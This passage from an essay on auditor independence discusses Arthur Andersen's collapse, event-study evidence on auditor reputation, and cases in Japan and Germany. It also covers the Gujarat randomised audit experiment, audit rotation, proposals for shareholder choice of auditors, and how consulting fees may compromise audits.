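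McLennan and Park's result makes this problem harder to solve. In their model, a trusted auditor refuses bribes because a barrier to new competitors protects its high fees. Coffee worries that such a barrier also leaves clients with no better auditor to switch to. Letting more firms into the market would make it easier for clients to leave after a scandal, but it could also reduce the profits that give an auditor a reason to avoid one.

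## What Arthur Andersen's collapse shows about auditor reputation

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms in the world in 2001, and by the end of August 2002 it had stopped auditing listed companies. If investors had lost faith in its audits, its other clients' share prices should have fallen, and those clients should have moved to auditors whom investors still trusted. But prosecutors also charged the firm with a crime, and a company has reason to leave an auditor that may soon close even if it trusts the auditor's work. Much of the research on Andersen tries to separate the effect of any loss of reputation from the effect of the criminal charge.

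### From Waste Management to the Supreme Court

- 1998: Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, published a large restatement, meaning a correction of accounts it had already published. Andersen had approved the original accounts. Sunbeam, an appliance maker that Andersen also audited, restated its accounts later that year.
- June 2001: Andersen settled with the SEC over Waste Management. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, call the settlement unprecedented for its time. It included a $7 million fine and a permanent injunction against further violations.
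- November and December 2001: Enron restated several years of accounts and then filed for bankruptcy. Andersen had kept a whole floor of auditors at the company all year round, according to the Journal of Accountancy.
- 10 January 2002: Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a significant number of documents from the Enron audit.
- 14 March 2002: The Department of Justice announced Andersen's indictment for obstruction of justice.
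- March to August 2002: Clients left in large numbers. A jury convicted the firm in June.
- May 2005: The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

Problems with several of Andersen's audits were public before Enron collapsed. Skinner and Srinivasan, citing Ball (2009), report that Andersen eventually settled the resulting lawsuits for $27 million over Waste Management (including the SEC settlement), $110 million over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. The total, $354 million, was about 4 per cent of one year's revenue. Ball also reports that Andersen began to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems became public.

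### How an event study works

An event study tests whether share prices moved abnormally in the days around a piece of news. The researcher first uses past prices to estimate how each company's shares normally move with the market. The expected return is a + bM, where M is the market's return (its percentage gain or loss) and a and b are the estimates for that company. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

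Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market, and a is zero. If the market falls 1 per cent over three days and the company's shares fall 3.2 per cent, the expected return is −1.2 per cent and the abnormal return is −2 per cent. The researcher averages the abnormal returns of all the auditor's clients and tests whether chance would often produce an average that large.

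The effect of chance on the average return is easy to underestimate, because shares in similar companies tend to move together even after adjusting for the market. Suppose each company's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. If 284 companies moved independently, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.3 per cent, and an average fall of 2 per cent would almost certainly not be due to chance. If each pair of companies had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average would be about 1.6 per cent, and the same fall could easily be due to chance. Skinner and Srinivasan deal with this by treating all of an auditor's clients as a single portfolio and comparing its returns on the event days with its returns on hundreds of other days.

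A fall in clients' share prices that is too large to be chance may still have nothing to do with trust in the auditor. Other news may have arrived on the same days, or investors may expect the clients to spend money finding a new auditor. Investors may also doubt that the old auditor could pay if shareholders sued it. Accounting researchers call this the insurance explanation, because an auditor with enough money to pay damages partly insures investors against false accounts. When Laventhol and Horwath, then the seventh-largest American audit firm, went bankrupt, its clients' shares fell, which fits the insurance explanation as well as it fits lost reputation.

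### The dispute over January and March 2002

In *Shredded Reputation* (2002), Chaney and Philipich studied 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, over the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents. The clients lost about 2 per cent of their market value, and those audited by the Houston office, which had handled Enron, lost about 4 per cent. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now thought less of the quality of Andersen's audits, but they could not show that investors were reacting to the fees Andersen earned from clients for non-audit work.

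The 284 Andersen clients in the study lost an average of $37.1 million each, or more than $10 billion combined. Vanderbilt University's press release about the research, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002), mistakenly gives $37.1 million as the combined loss. A 2 per cent loss would add up to that only if the average company were worth about $6.5 million, which is tiny for the S&P 1500.

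Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attribute the January losses to other news. Oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients came from a different mix of industries than those of the other four big firms. According to Nelson and colleagues, these facts together explain why Andersen's clients lost more than its rivals' clients and why the Houston clients lost more than the rest.

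An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose oil companies lose 8 per cent and all other companies lose 0.5 per cent, whoever audits them. Oil companies make up 5 per cent of the rivals' clients, 20 per cent of Andersen's and 45 per cent of those at Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron. The average loss is then about 0.9 per cent for the rivals' clients, 2 per cent for Andersen's and 3.9 per cent for the Houston office's. Someone who ignored the oil price would see that Andersen's clients lost more than its rivals' and that the Houston office's clients lost the most, even though no investor had considered who the auditor was.

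So the January result is weak evidence that investors punished Andersen. Prices did fall, but an oil shock would also produce the extra loss in Houston, which looked like the best sign that Andersen was the cause.

Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, studied a broad sample of Andersen's clients around its indictment in March. These clients also lost value, and they lost significantly more when the fees they paid suggested a threat to Andersen's independence. Among companies that quickly dismissed Andersen, shares did better if the company named another big firm as the replacement than if it chose a smaller firm or named none.

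The oil-price objection concerns three days in January and doesn't easily explain why losses in March were linked to the fees that clients paid, so it weakens the March result less. But Nelson and colleagues also found little support for a reputation effect at two other Enron-related events, which is a reason for caution. The March losses are also hard to interpret because, by the time of the indictment, clients could expect to need a new auditor soon and Andersen's ability to pay damages was in doubt. A client that bought a lot of consulting may have been large and complicated, so that changing auditors would cost it more. Investors might also have preferred a big replacement auditor because it had more money to pay them if something went wrong.

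Cahan and colleagues (2009), as summarised by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that Andersen's clients outside the United States also lost value when news about Enron came out. This somewhat supports the reputation explanation, since these clients were not part of the Houston oil business, though oil prices affect companies everywhere.

### Germany and Japan, where investors rarely sue auditors

The insurance explanation is weaker in countries where shareholders can recover little from an auditor, such as Germany, where the law caps damages. KPMG had audited ComROAD, a company on Frankfurt's Neuer Markt, since the company was founded in 1995. KPMG resigned in February 2002, and a special audit then found that much of ComROAD's revenue consisted of fictitious sales involving a sham company in Asia. KPMG withdrew its approval of three years of accounts and said it would re-examine the accounts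 of all its clients on the Neuer Markt.

Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that KPMG's clients had abnormal share-price losses of 3 per cent around the events of the ComROAD scandal. The losses were larger at companies that probably had a greater need for a good audit. Koch and Großeastroth (2022) report in *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers* that KPMG also lost twice as many clients in 2002 as in an average earlier year. But most of the departing clients were small and had listed recently, like ComROAD, and Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have dropped such clients itself because they now looked risky.

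Japan is a cleaner test of auditor reputation, because investors there hardly ever sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, audited the cosmetics company Kanebo, which had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. The ChuoAoyama auditors who stood trial pleaded guilty to taking part. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audit business for two months. Around the same time, PwC split the firm, renaming most of it Misuzu and moving some of the most valuable clients, such as Toyota and Sony, to a smaller new firm, Aarata.

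Skinner and Srinivasan counted 469 listed companies that used ChuoAoyama before the suspension. A year later the successor firms had 362 clients between them, 107 (23 per cent) fewer. The other large Japanese firms usually lost about 1 per cent of their clients a year. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, and companies with a dominant owner-manager were less likely to.

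Clients sometimes change firms because their auditors have moved, which isn't evidence of lost trust. Partners in Japan sign audit reports in their own names, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether clients had followed them. None of the clients that left PwC's firms in 2006 kept a signatory from the year before. Misuzu's remaining clients had to move in 2007, after a scandal at another client led to the firm's closure. Between 27 and 54 per cent of them, depending on the firm they joined, kept at least one signatory.

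These results favour lost trust as the explanation, with two qualifications. First, clients began leaving in large numbers only after the regulator acted, not when the scandal became public. Prosecutors searched the firm's offices and charged its auditors in 2005, yet the firm had 471 clients in one financial year and 469 in the next. Second, the suspension made leaving easier. Japanese companies are supposed to have an auditor at all times, so a client that had to find a temporary one had already done part of the work of switching.

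The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients hardly reacted to the Kanebo affair. Over eleven events, their average abnormal return as a portfolio was −0.15 per cent, which was borderline statistically significant. News of ChuoAoyama's problems came out over about two years, so investors may have adjusted gradually on days that researchers could not identify. Client departures seem to be the better measure here, and they are closer to what the auditor loses, since a fall in a client's share price does not directly cost the audit firm anything.

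### EY after Wirecard

A more recent German case shows how long an auditor can take to lose its reputation. EY had audited the payments company Wirecard since 2009. In June 2020 it refused to approve the latest financial statements because it could find no proof that trust accounts supposed to contain €1.9 billion existed, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. In a magazine survey, 40 per cent of executives said they would not hire EY for an audit.

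Koch and Großeastroth followed 90 of Germany's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2022. EY lost none of them as clients in 2021. In 2022 it lost eight, a third of its total. No rule required any of the eight to change auditor, and seven went to other Big Four firms. A new auditor has to win a formal tender, which can take close to a year, so the tender process may explain some of the delay.

Shareholders seemed less concerned than the executives in the survey. German shareholders vote on the auditor every year, and the average vote against EY fell from 3.19 per cent before Wirecard's insolvency to 2.62 per cent after it. At the eight companies that left EY, shareholders had opposed it more than at the others for years before the scandal, 5.36 per cent against 1.22 per cent. Wirecard may therefore have prompted clients to leave that were already unhappy with EY. All eight came from the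 index of medium-sized companies, and EY kept its clients among the 30 largest, whereas in Japan the bigger companies were more likely to leave.

Unlike ChuoAoyama's clients, these clients left before the regulator ruled, although a parliamentary inquiry had already commissioned a report that raised doubts about EY's audits. In April 2023 the German regulator barred EY from taking on new listed audit clients for two years, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), and fined the firm.

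### Did the indictment or lost trust kill Andersen?

Barton (2005), cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that 95 per cent of the clients that left Andersen did so after the indictment. Autore, Billingsley and Schneller (2009), in *Information uncertainty and auditor reputation*, write that Andersen's reputation deteriorated considerably in January but that the March indictment ensured its collapse. Clients could not safely wait for the verdict, because a conviction would bar the firm from practising before the SEC, and a company whose auditor closes halfway through the year may miss the deadline for its accounts.

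The timing of the departures does not settle whether the indictment drove clients away. Many American companies put their choice of auditor to shareholders in the spring, so some clients that had lost faith in January would have left in March or April even without the indictment. EY's experience suggests that others would have taken a year or two to leave.

Still, no comparable firm lost nearly all its clients through loss of trust alone. ChuoAoyama lost 23 per cent of its clients after its suspension, and EY lost a third of its largest German clients. These scandals were smaller and in other countries, so a firm with Andersen's record might have lost more. But a firm can survive such losses, and ChuoAoyama shut down only after another client's accounts came into question. On this evidence, the indictment probably caused Andersen's collapse, and loss of trust alone would have left the firm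 smaller.

Skinner and Srinivasan say that the Waste Management settlement helped lead to Andersen's indictment. The settlement gave prosecutors reason to treat the firm as a repeat offender, so Andersen's bad reputation may have hurt it most through its effect on them. The Supreme Court's reversal of the conviction came too late to save the firm, almost three years after it had given up its audits of listed companies.

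### Whether fear of exposure restrained anyone beforehand

A penalty after exposure deters only people who expect it. Suppose Andersen's partners had known that the firm would lose between a quarter and a third of its other business if exposed, as the Japanese and German cases suggest. On the break-even calculation used earlier for Enron, approving false accounts would then have been profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 3 or 4 per cent. Andersen approved the accounts, so the people responsible may have thought exposure very unlikely, underestimated the damage, had more to gain personally than the firm did, or failed to see that the accounts were false.

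Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, favoured the second explanation in a University of Washington article written while Andersen was still trying to recover. He argued that executives at both Enron and Andersen had underestimated the value of reputation. He relied on a study he wrote with John Lott of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. The companies' shares lost $60.8 million in value on average. Fines and other legal costs explained only 5.5 per cent of the loss, and Karpoff attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. He expected the scandal to make reputation a stronger deterrent and thought tighter regulation unnecessary.

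The study concerns companies accused of fraud, so its findings don't apply directly to their auditors. Enron's trading partners could stop dealing with it overnight, while an auditor's clients face a costly search for a replacement. Part of the fall in share price after an accounting fraud may also be a correction, because false profits had inflated the price. And if executives routinely underestimate what a scandal will cost them, as Karpoff says of these two companies, a large penalty does little to prevent the misconduct.

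Andersen's partners had little reason to expect ruin. The firm signed Enron's accounts for 2000 early in 2001, before the SEC's settlement over Waste Management, and even what it eventually paid for its earlier failures was small compared with its revenue. Japanese regulators had also mostly imposed mild sanctions on auditors. The larger of the two firms that merged into ChuoAoyama in 2000 had already been the auditor in three accounting scandals, and ChuoAoyama's auditors still helped Kanebo falsify its accounts.

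Coffee reports that Andersen audited 21 per cent of the Big Five's clients but accounted for only 15 per cent of their restatements, about 30 per cent fewer than its share of clients would predict. If restatements measured bad auditing, Andersen would have been better than its rivals. That counts against explaining Enron by a uniquely corrupt firm. However much fear of exposure restrained auditors, it seems to have restrained Andersen no less than the other firms.

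Restatements are a poor measure of how well auditors restrain their clients, though. A company restates only after someone finds the error and makes it correct the accounts, so an auditor that never challenges its clients might have fewer restatements than a strict one. Counting restatements also gives a small technical correction the same weight as Enron's. Refusals are even harder to study, because when an auditor makes a client change its figures before publication, outsiders usually never find out.

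## When the client chooses and pays its own auditor

An auditor that refuses to sign a company's accounts may lose the client, and the managers whose figures it rejected usually have a lot of influence over whether it keeps the work. They negotiate the fee and advise the board on whether to reappoint the firm. Shareholders benefit from the refusal, but they normally just vote once a year on the board's candidate. An audit firm that wants more work therefore has to win over managers, and investors' trust helps it only as far as managers value that trust. Managers may also be able to offer auditors jobs. Coffee cites a finding that two-thirds of chief financial officers at large British companies once worked for a Big Four firm, so some auditors may be checking the figures of a future employer.

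### Why auditing may sell as a commodity

Reformers usually blame poor audits on auditors' consulting work or on the small number of large audit firms. Coffee thinks both explanations may be partly right, but that the deeper problem may be that many managers prefer a deferential audit. In 2015 shares and options made up about 60 per cent of chief executives' pay at the large American companies in the S&P 500. An executive paid this way gains from an auditor who doesn't argue about when to count a sale as revenue.

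Investors could counter this if they recognised good audits and paid more for the shares of companies that had them. Suppose a careful audit costs $500,000, a perfunctory one costs $350,000, and both end in the same signed report. If investors can't tell them apart, the careful audit doesn't raise the share price, and managers have no reason to spend the extra $150,000. The careful firm then loses clients or becomes less careful. Coffee fears that auditing has become a "commodity" business of this kind, in which firms win clients by being cheap and accommodating.

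If Coffee is right, more competition could make audits worse. He points to credit rating agencies, which are also paid by the companies they rate. As competition among them increased before the 2008 financial crisis, they inflated their ratings for fear of losing clients. Strobl and Xia come closer to isolating the effect of who pays by comparing the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. According to the summary in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

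Coffee offers his diagnosis as a possibility and mentions two facts that count against it. Clients pay the Big Four more than they would pay smaller firms, apparently to satisfy investors, and some clients leave an auditor after a scandal. So investors seem to distinguish famous firms from unknown ones, and they sometimes notice when a firm is disgraced, even if they can rarely judge a single audit.

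### What it costs to fire an auditor

SEC rules require an American listed company to announce within four business days that it has dismissed its auditor or that the auditor has resigned. The company must also describe any serious disagreement with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit in the last two financial years, even if they settled it. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version, and the company must file the letter publicly. In some circumstances the company must also disclose that it consulted the new auditor beforehand about a doubtful transaction, which makes opinion shopping harder to hide. EU law is stricter in principle, because a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a difference of opinion about accounting treatment does not count.

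These rules protect an auditor by making a client's threat to leave less believable. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that the client would certainly leave if the auditor refused to sign. Suppose instead that it would leave with probability q. Refusing is then worth (1 − q)G on average, because the auditor may keep the client, and signing false accounts pays only when

p < qG / (G + L)

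If exposure would have cost Andersen 5 per cent of its other business, the break-even chance of exposure was about 18 per cent. If Enron had been only 25 per cent likely to leave after a refusal, the break-even chance would have fallen to about 4 per cent.

But the American rules apply only to open disagreements. An auditor that gives way as soon as the client seems displeased may have no disagreement to report. A company can also wait until the year's audit is finished, invite bids from other firms and say it wanted a lower fee. The departing auditor may hesitate to write a damaging letter, because managers of other companies may read it when choosing their own auditors.

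### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues had created a small audit market in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to see what would happen if the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly. In 2013 they knew of no other market that worked this way.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a certified audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can decertify a firm for false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while researchers estimated that proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common type in their study, would cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that auditors often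 skipped some measurements and made up the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied the 473 small and medium-sized factories that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reformed system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
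- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

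Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of readings for airborne particles at these factories as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

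The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors and according to the back-checks. It combines the researchers' estimates for all pollutants.

| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

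Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their pollutant concentrations averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions but still exceeded it. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

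The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result, because a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

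The experiment also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced it as a package. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing a better audit, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned. The researchers estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

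### How far the result carries over to company audits

Nobody can check an estimate of how many customers will repay their loans the way an engineer can check a chimney reading, by returning ten days later to measure the same gas. A second accountant might reach a different figure even if the first was honest, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate. The closest equivalent to a back-check is an inspection by the audit regulator, which reviews the auditor's work on a sample of clients.

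Company auditors also need time to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside body could assign them for several years at a time. They add that reputation may restrain auditors more in a market with few firms, so the reform might improve less there, but recent American history makes them doubt that reputation is enough. Cheating in Gujarat was also crude, whereas an accounting firm that accepts an optimistic estimate has usually done a good deal of real work first and may persuade itself that the estimate is reasonable.

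The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The study is still the strongest evidence here that the way a client hires and pays its auditor affects what the auditor reports, because the factories that lost the right to choose their auditor were selected at random. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at a listed company.

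### Audit committees and compulsory rotation

After Enron, American lawmakers took the formal choice of auditor away from managers but left it inside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee, a group of independent directors, directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and managers. In principle this helps an auditor who refuses to sign, because managers no longer decide alone whether to keep the firm. Britain's corporate governance code similarly gives the committee the main responsibility for recommending an auditor.

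Committee members work part-time, though, and rely on managers for much of what they know about the auditor's work. A committee may hear that the auditor is slow and expensive without learning that it is slow because it asks good questions. More than sixteen years after the Act, Coffee still thought it realistic to assume that management actually chooses the auditor. He gave no measurements to support this, so it is an informed judgement about how boards behave. He proposed that the regulator send the committee its evaluation of each deficient audit and ask what the committee intended to do about it. If the committee proved inadequate, the regulator could require the company to select a new committee.

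Compulsory rotation limits how long a company may keep the same audit firm. Three former SEC chairmen supported it before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, but the Act required only the partners in charge of the audit to change. The EU's 2014 Regulation sets a basic limit of ten years for listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states may extend this to twenty years if the company holds a public tender, or twenty-four if it appoints joint auditors. Britain requires a tender after ten years and a new firm after twenty.

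An auditor near the end of its term has fewer future fees to protect, so it loses less by refusing to sign. It also knows that a successor will soon examine the same accounts. But each new firm has to learn the client's business. In the earlier example, where a first audit costs $700,000 and later ones $500,000, rotation every ten years adds 4 per cent to the total cost of auditing, and rotation every three years adds 13 per cent.

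Coffee considers rotation necessary but warns that it gives managers more chances to pick the most accommodating auditor. Evidence from Gujarat supports the warning. Its rules already barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. Rotation didn't help much there because the factory chose the next auditor too. Rotation also doesn't necessarily bring new firms into the market. Coffee cites a count of 41 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, that had changed auditors since 2013, all of which chose another Big Four firm.

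### Public grades and a shareholder vote

Coffee's own plan would make auditors compete for investors' approval, so investors would first need to know which audits are good. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, already grades the audits it inspects, but on a scale from "good" to "significant improvement required", which Coffee thinks tells outsiders little. He would grade audits as excellent, satisfactory, deficient or failing, and have the regulator explain the two lowest grades. A fixed curve would stop it from rating nearly everyone highly. If an auditor's work for a client stayed poor for, say, three years, the regulator would publish the grades for that client. Repeated low grades could lead to compulsory replacement or a temporary ban on taking new audit clients.

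Shareholders would then need a way to act on the grades. Coffee proposes that holders of perhaps 10 per cent of the shares could nominate a rival auditor, and a majority vote would decide. He expects most investors to stay passive most of the time. But large fund managers already set general policies on matters common to all their companies, such as board diversity, and he thinks they could do the same for choosing among a handful of audit firms. Activist hedge funds, which buy stakes in troubled companies and campaign for changes, might also attack a badly graded auditor when they fight for board seats.

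The evidence on whether shareholders would use this power is mixed. In 2018 the shareholders of SIG, a struggling British supplier of building products, declined to reappoint Deloitte after doubts arose about the company's accounts. But in Germany the average vote against EY fell slightly after Wirecard's insolvency. Shareholders may also struggle to find a replacement. Coffee thinks a Big Four firm would be unlikely to challenge another, for fear of retaliation at its own clients, so the challenger would probably be a smaller firm. A smaller firm might be able to audit SIG, but a global bank may think that only one or two of the Big Four can handle its audit.

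Because the regulator inspects only some audits, its grades could make an unlucky firm look worse than a rival whose bad work went unexamined, although Coffee expects this to even out over time. A published low grade might also frighten investors in a company whose accounts turn out to be correct. Coffee answers that managers who feared such a grade would put less pressure on their auditor. He is more worried that the FRC, even if ordered to grade harshly, would prefer gentle private reprimands.

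The Gujarat researchers and Coffee agree that the audited party should not choose its own auditor, but they propose different remedies. Coffee doubts that a regulator would choose auditors better than shareholders would, and he expects officials to become less vigilant over time. Random assignment avoids part of this objection because drawing lots requires no judgement. But someone would still have to set the fee and check the work, and back-checks would not deter auditors from misreporting if the officials making them were complacent.

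### Britain and the EU in 2026

Britain came close to a wider reform after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. One official review recommended replacing the FRC with a stronger regulator. The competition regulator wanted closer official scrutiny of how companies appoint auditors, and wanted each large listed company to be audited jointly by two firms, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. According to AB magazine's *government reneges on audit reform*, the bill the government later promised contained only a fraction of the original proposals. It would have created the new regulator and applied the stricter rules for public-interest companies to large private ones. *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill*, from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that the bill aimed to hold directors to account for their reporting duties. These provisions would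 have strengthened supervision, but they would not in themselves have changed who picks the auditor.

The government dropped the bill in January 2026. The minister responsible, McDougall (2026), wrote to a parliamentary committee that some of the measures would raise costs for business, that audit quality had improved considerably since Carillion, and that parliamentary time was short. He still intends to put the FRC on a statutory footing when time allows. The Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the ministers' justifications "specious". It notes that the FRC lacks powers to promote competition among auditors and warns that progress since 2018 could erode as political attention drifts.

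Recent assessments of audit quality give the minister some support. Umesh (2026), in *FRC’s latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*, reports that Dean Beale, head of the Centre for Public Interest Audit, read the regulator's July findings as a consolidation of earlier gains rather than faster improvement. The FRC (2026) designed the review partly to help audit committees make decisions. It covers the whole market and combines file inspections with an assessment of each firm's quality controls. The review provides some of the information Coffee wanted, but shareholders have gained no new power to nominate an auditor.

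According to Mondaq's *Corporate Reporting*, a separate government consultation on company reporting includes a proposal to make companies notify Companies House, the public register of British companies, when they appoint or remove an auditor. Another proposal would extend the audit exemption for small companies to medium-sized ones, so some companies would no longer need an auditor.

The EU's 2014 rules also leave the search for an auditor with the company. After a tender, the audit committee normally recommends at least two candidates and states which it prefers, and the shareholders' meeting appoints the auditor. Shareholders with 5 per cent of a listed company can ask a court to dismiss its auditor, but only on proper grounds. Coffee's plan would let shareholders replace an auditor simply because they wanted a stricter one.

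## Selling consulting to audit clients

An auditor that refuses to sign false accounts may risk more than the audit fee. By the late 1990s the large audit firms also sold their audit clients tax advice, software systems and management consulting, and many clients paid more for these services than for the audit. Using one service to sell a client other, more profitable ones is called cross-selling.

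### How the audit became a way in

In an interview with Multinational Monitor soon after Enron's collapse, Coffee said that auditors' professional journals often treated the audit as a "portal of entry". The audit brought the firm into regular contact with the client's treasurer and chief financial officer, who could then buy software consulting or management advice. Audit income grew slowly because there are only so many large companies to audit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the use of non-audit services grew by 26 per cent a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9 per cent for audits. Consulting's share of audit firms' gross fees from SEC-registered clients rose from 12 per cent in 1990 to 32 per cent in 1999.

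Few outsiders knew how much consulting individual companies bought from their auditors until February 2001, when the SEC began making companies publish their auditors' fees. The SEC had relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients bought non-audit services. Stanford GSB (2001) reported that, according to the new filings, over 95 per cent did, and more than half paid more for these services than for the audit. Sprint, a telephone company, paid Ernst & Young $2.5 million for its audit and $63.8 million for other work. General Electric paid KPMG $24 million for the audit and more than three times that for other services. In a later survey, large Chicago companies paid their auditors on average three times as much for consulting as for the audit.

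A firm that expects to sell consulting can afford to lose money on the audit. In the low-balling described earlier, the firm recovered a first-year discount through later audit fees. A firm that also sells consulting may never need to raise the audit fee. If an audit costs $500,000 to perform, the firm can charge $400,000, sell the client $1 million of consulting at a 25 per cent profit, and come out $150,000 ahead. But if it honestly refuses to approve the client's accounts and loses the consulting as a result, it is left with an audit that loses $100,000.

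There is some indirect evidence that firms did this. *Does Consulting Lead to Audit Lowballing* (Causholli, Knechel and MacGregor, 2007, preliminary draft) found that companies that had bought a lot of non-audit services from their auditors saw abnormal increases in audit fees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted those sales. Fees would rise like this if consulting had been subsidising cheap audits. But the Act also made audits more laborious, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may be the complicated ones whose audits needed the most extra work.

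### A punishment that nobody else sees

Dismissing an auditor is costly, and disclosure rules make it public. Coffee's central argument in his article on Enron is that a company can cut the auditor's consulting work at little cost and without announcing it. The company can let a project lapse or give the next one to a rival. The audit firm will understand why, and may replace the partner who displeased the client. The company can also reward a cooperative auditor with more consulting work.

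Defenders of consulting reasonably replied that the audit fee alone already compromises the auditor. A firm willing to approve false accounts for money could do it just to keep the audit, and a ban on consulting can't remove that temptation as long as companies pay for their own audits. Coffee accepted that auditors want to keep their audit clients, but argued that a client can rarely threaten to dismiss its auditor, because carrying out the threat would alert investors and the SEC, whereas it can easily threaten to cancel consulting.

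The earlier break-even calculation can show how much this matters. Let A be a client's yearly audit fee and C its consulting fee. After a refusal, the client dismisses its auditor with probability q and cancels the consulting with probability r. Refusing therefore costs the firm qA + rC on average. Signing puts both fees at risk, along with the other business L that the firm would lose on exposure, and so it pays when

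p < (qA + rC) / (A + C + L)

In its last year as Enron's auditor, Andersen received about $27 million for auditing and $28 million for consulting. If exposure would have cost it 5 per cent of its other business, L is $465 million. With an invented q of 25 per cent and r of 90 per cent, signing pays if the chance of exposure is below about 6 per cent. If Enron had paid the same $55 million entirely as an audit fee, that threshold would be about 2.6 per cent. So the consulting work could have given Andersen more reason to give way, even though the total fee was the same.

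Consulting fees also usually have more room to grow than audit fees. Andersen hoped to earn $100 million a year from Enron, and most of that would have had to come from more consulting. A client that might buy that much consulting can offer its auditor a lot without an explicit bribe.

The argument depends on r being much larger than q, which won't be true for every client. A company halfway through installing its auditor's software would find it awkward to stop, so it may only be able to threaten to withhold the next project. Cutting consulting is also a little less private than it was, because a sharp cut now shows up in the yearly fee disclosure, although the reason for it doesn't.

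### Did consulting lead to worse accounts?

The 2001 disclosures let researchers compare companies that bought a lot from their auditors with companies that bought little. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson looked for signs of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to reach a desired profit figure. Their sample was 3,074 non-financial companies that filed the new disclosures between February and June 2001.

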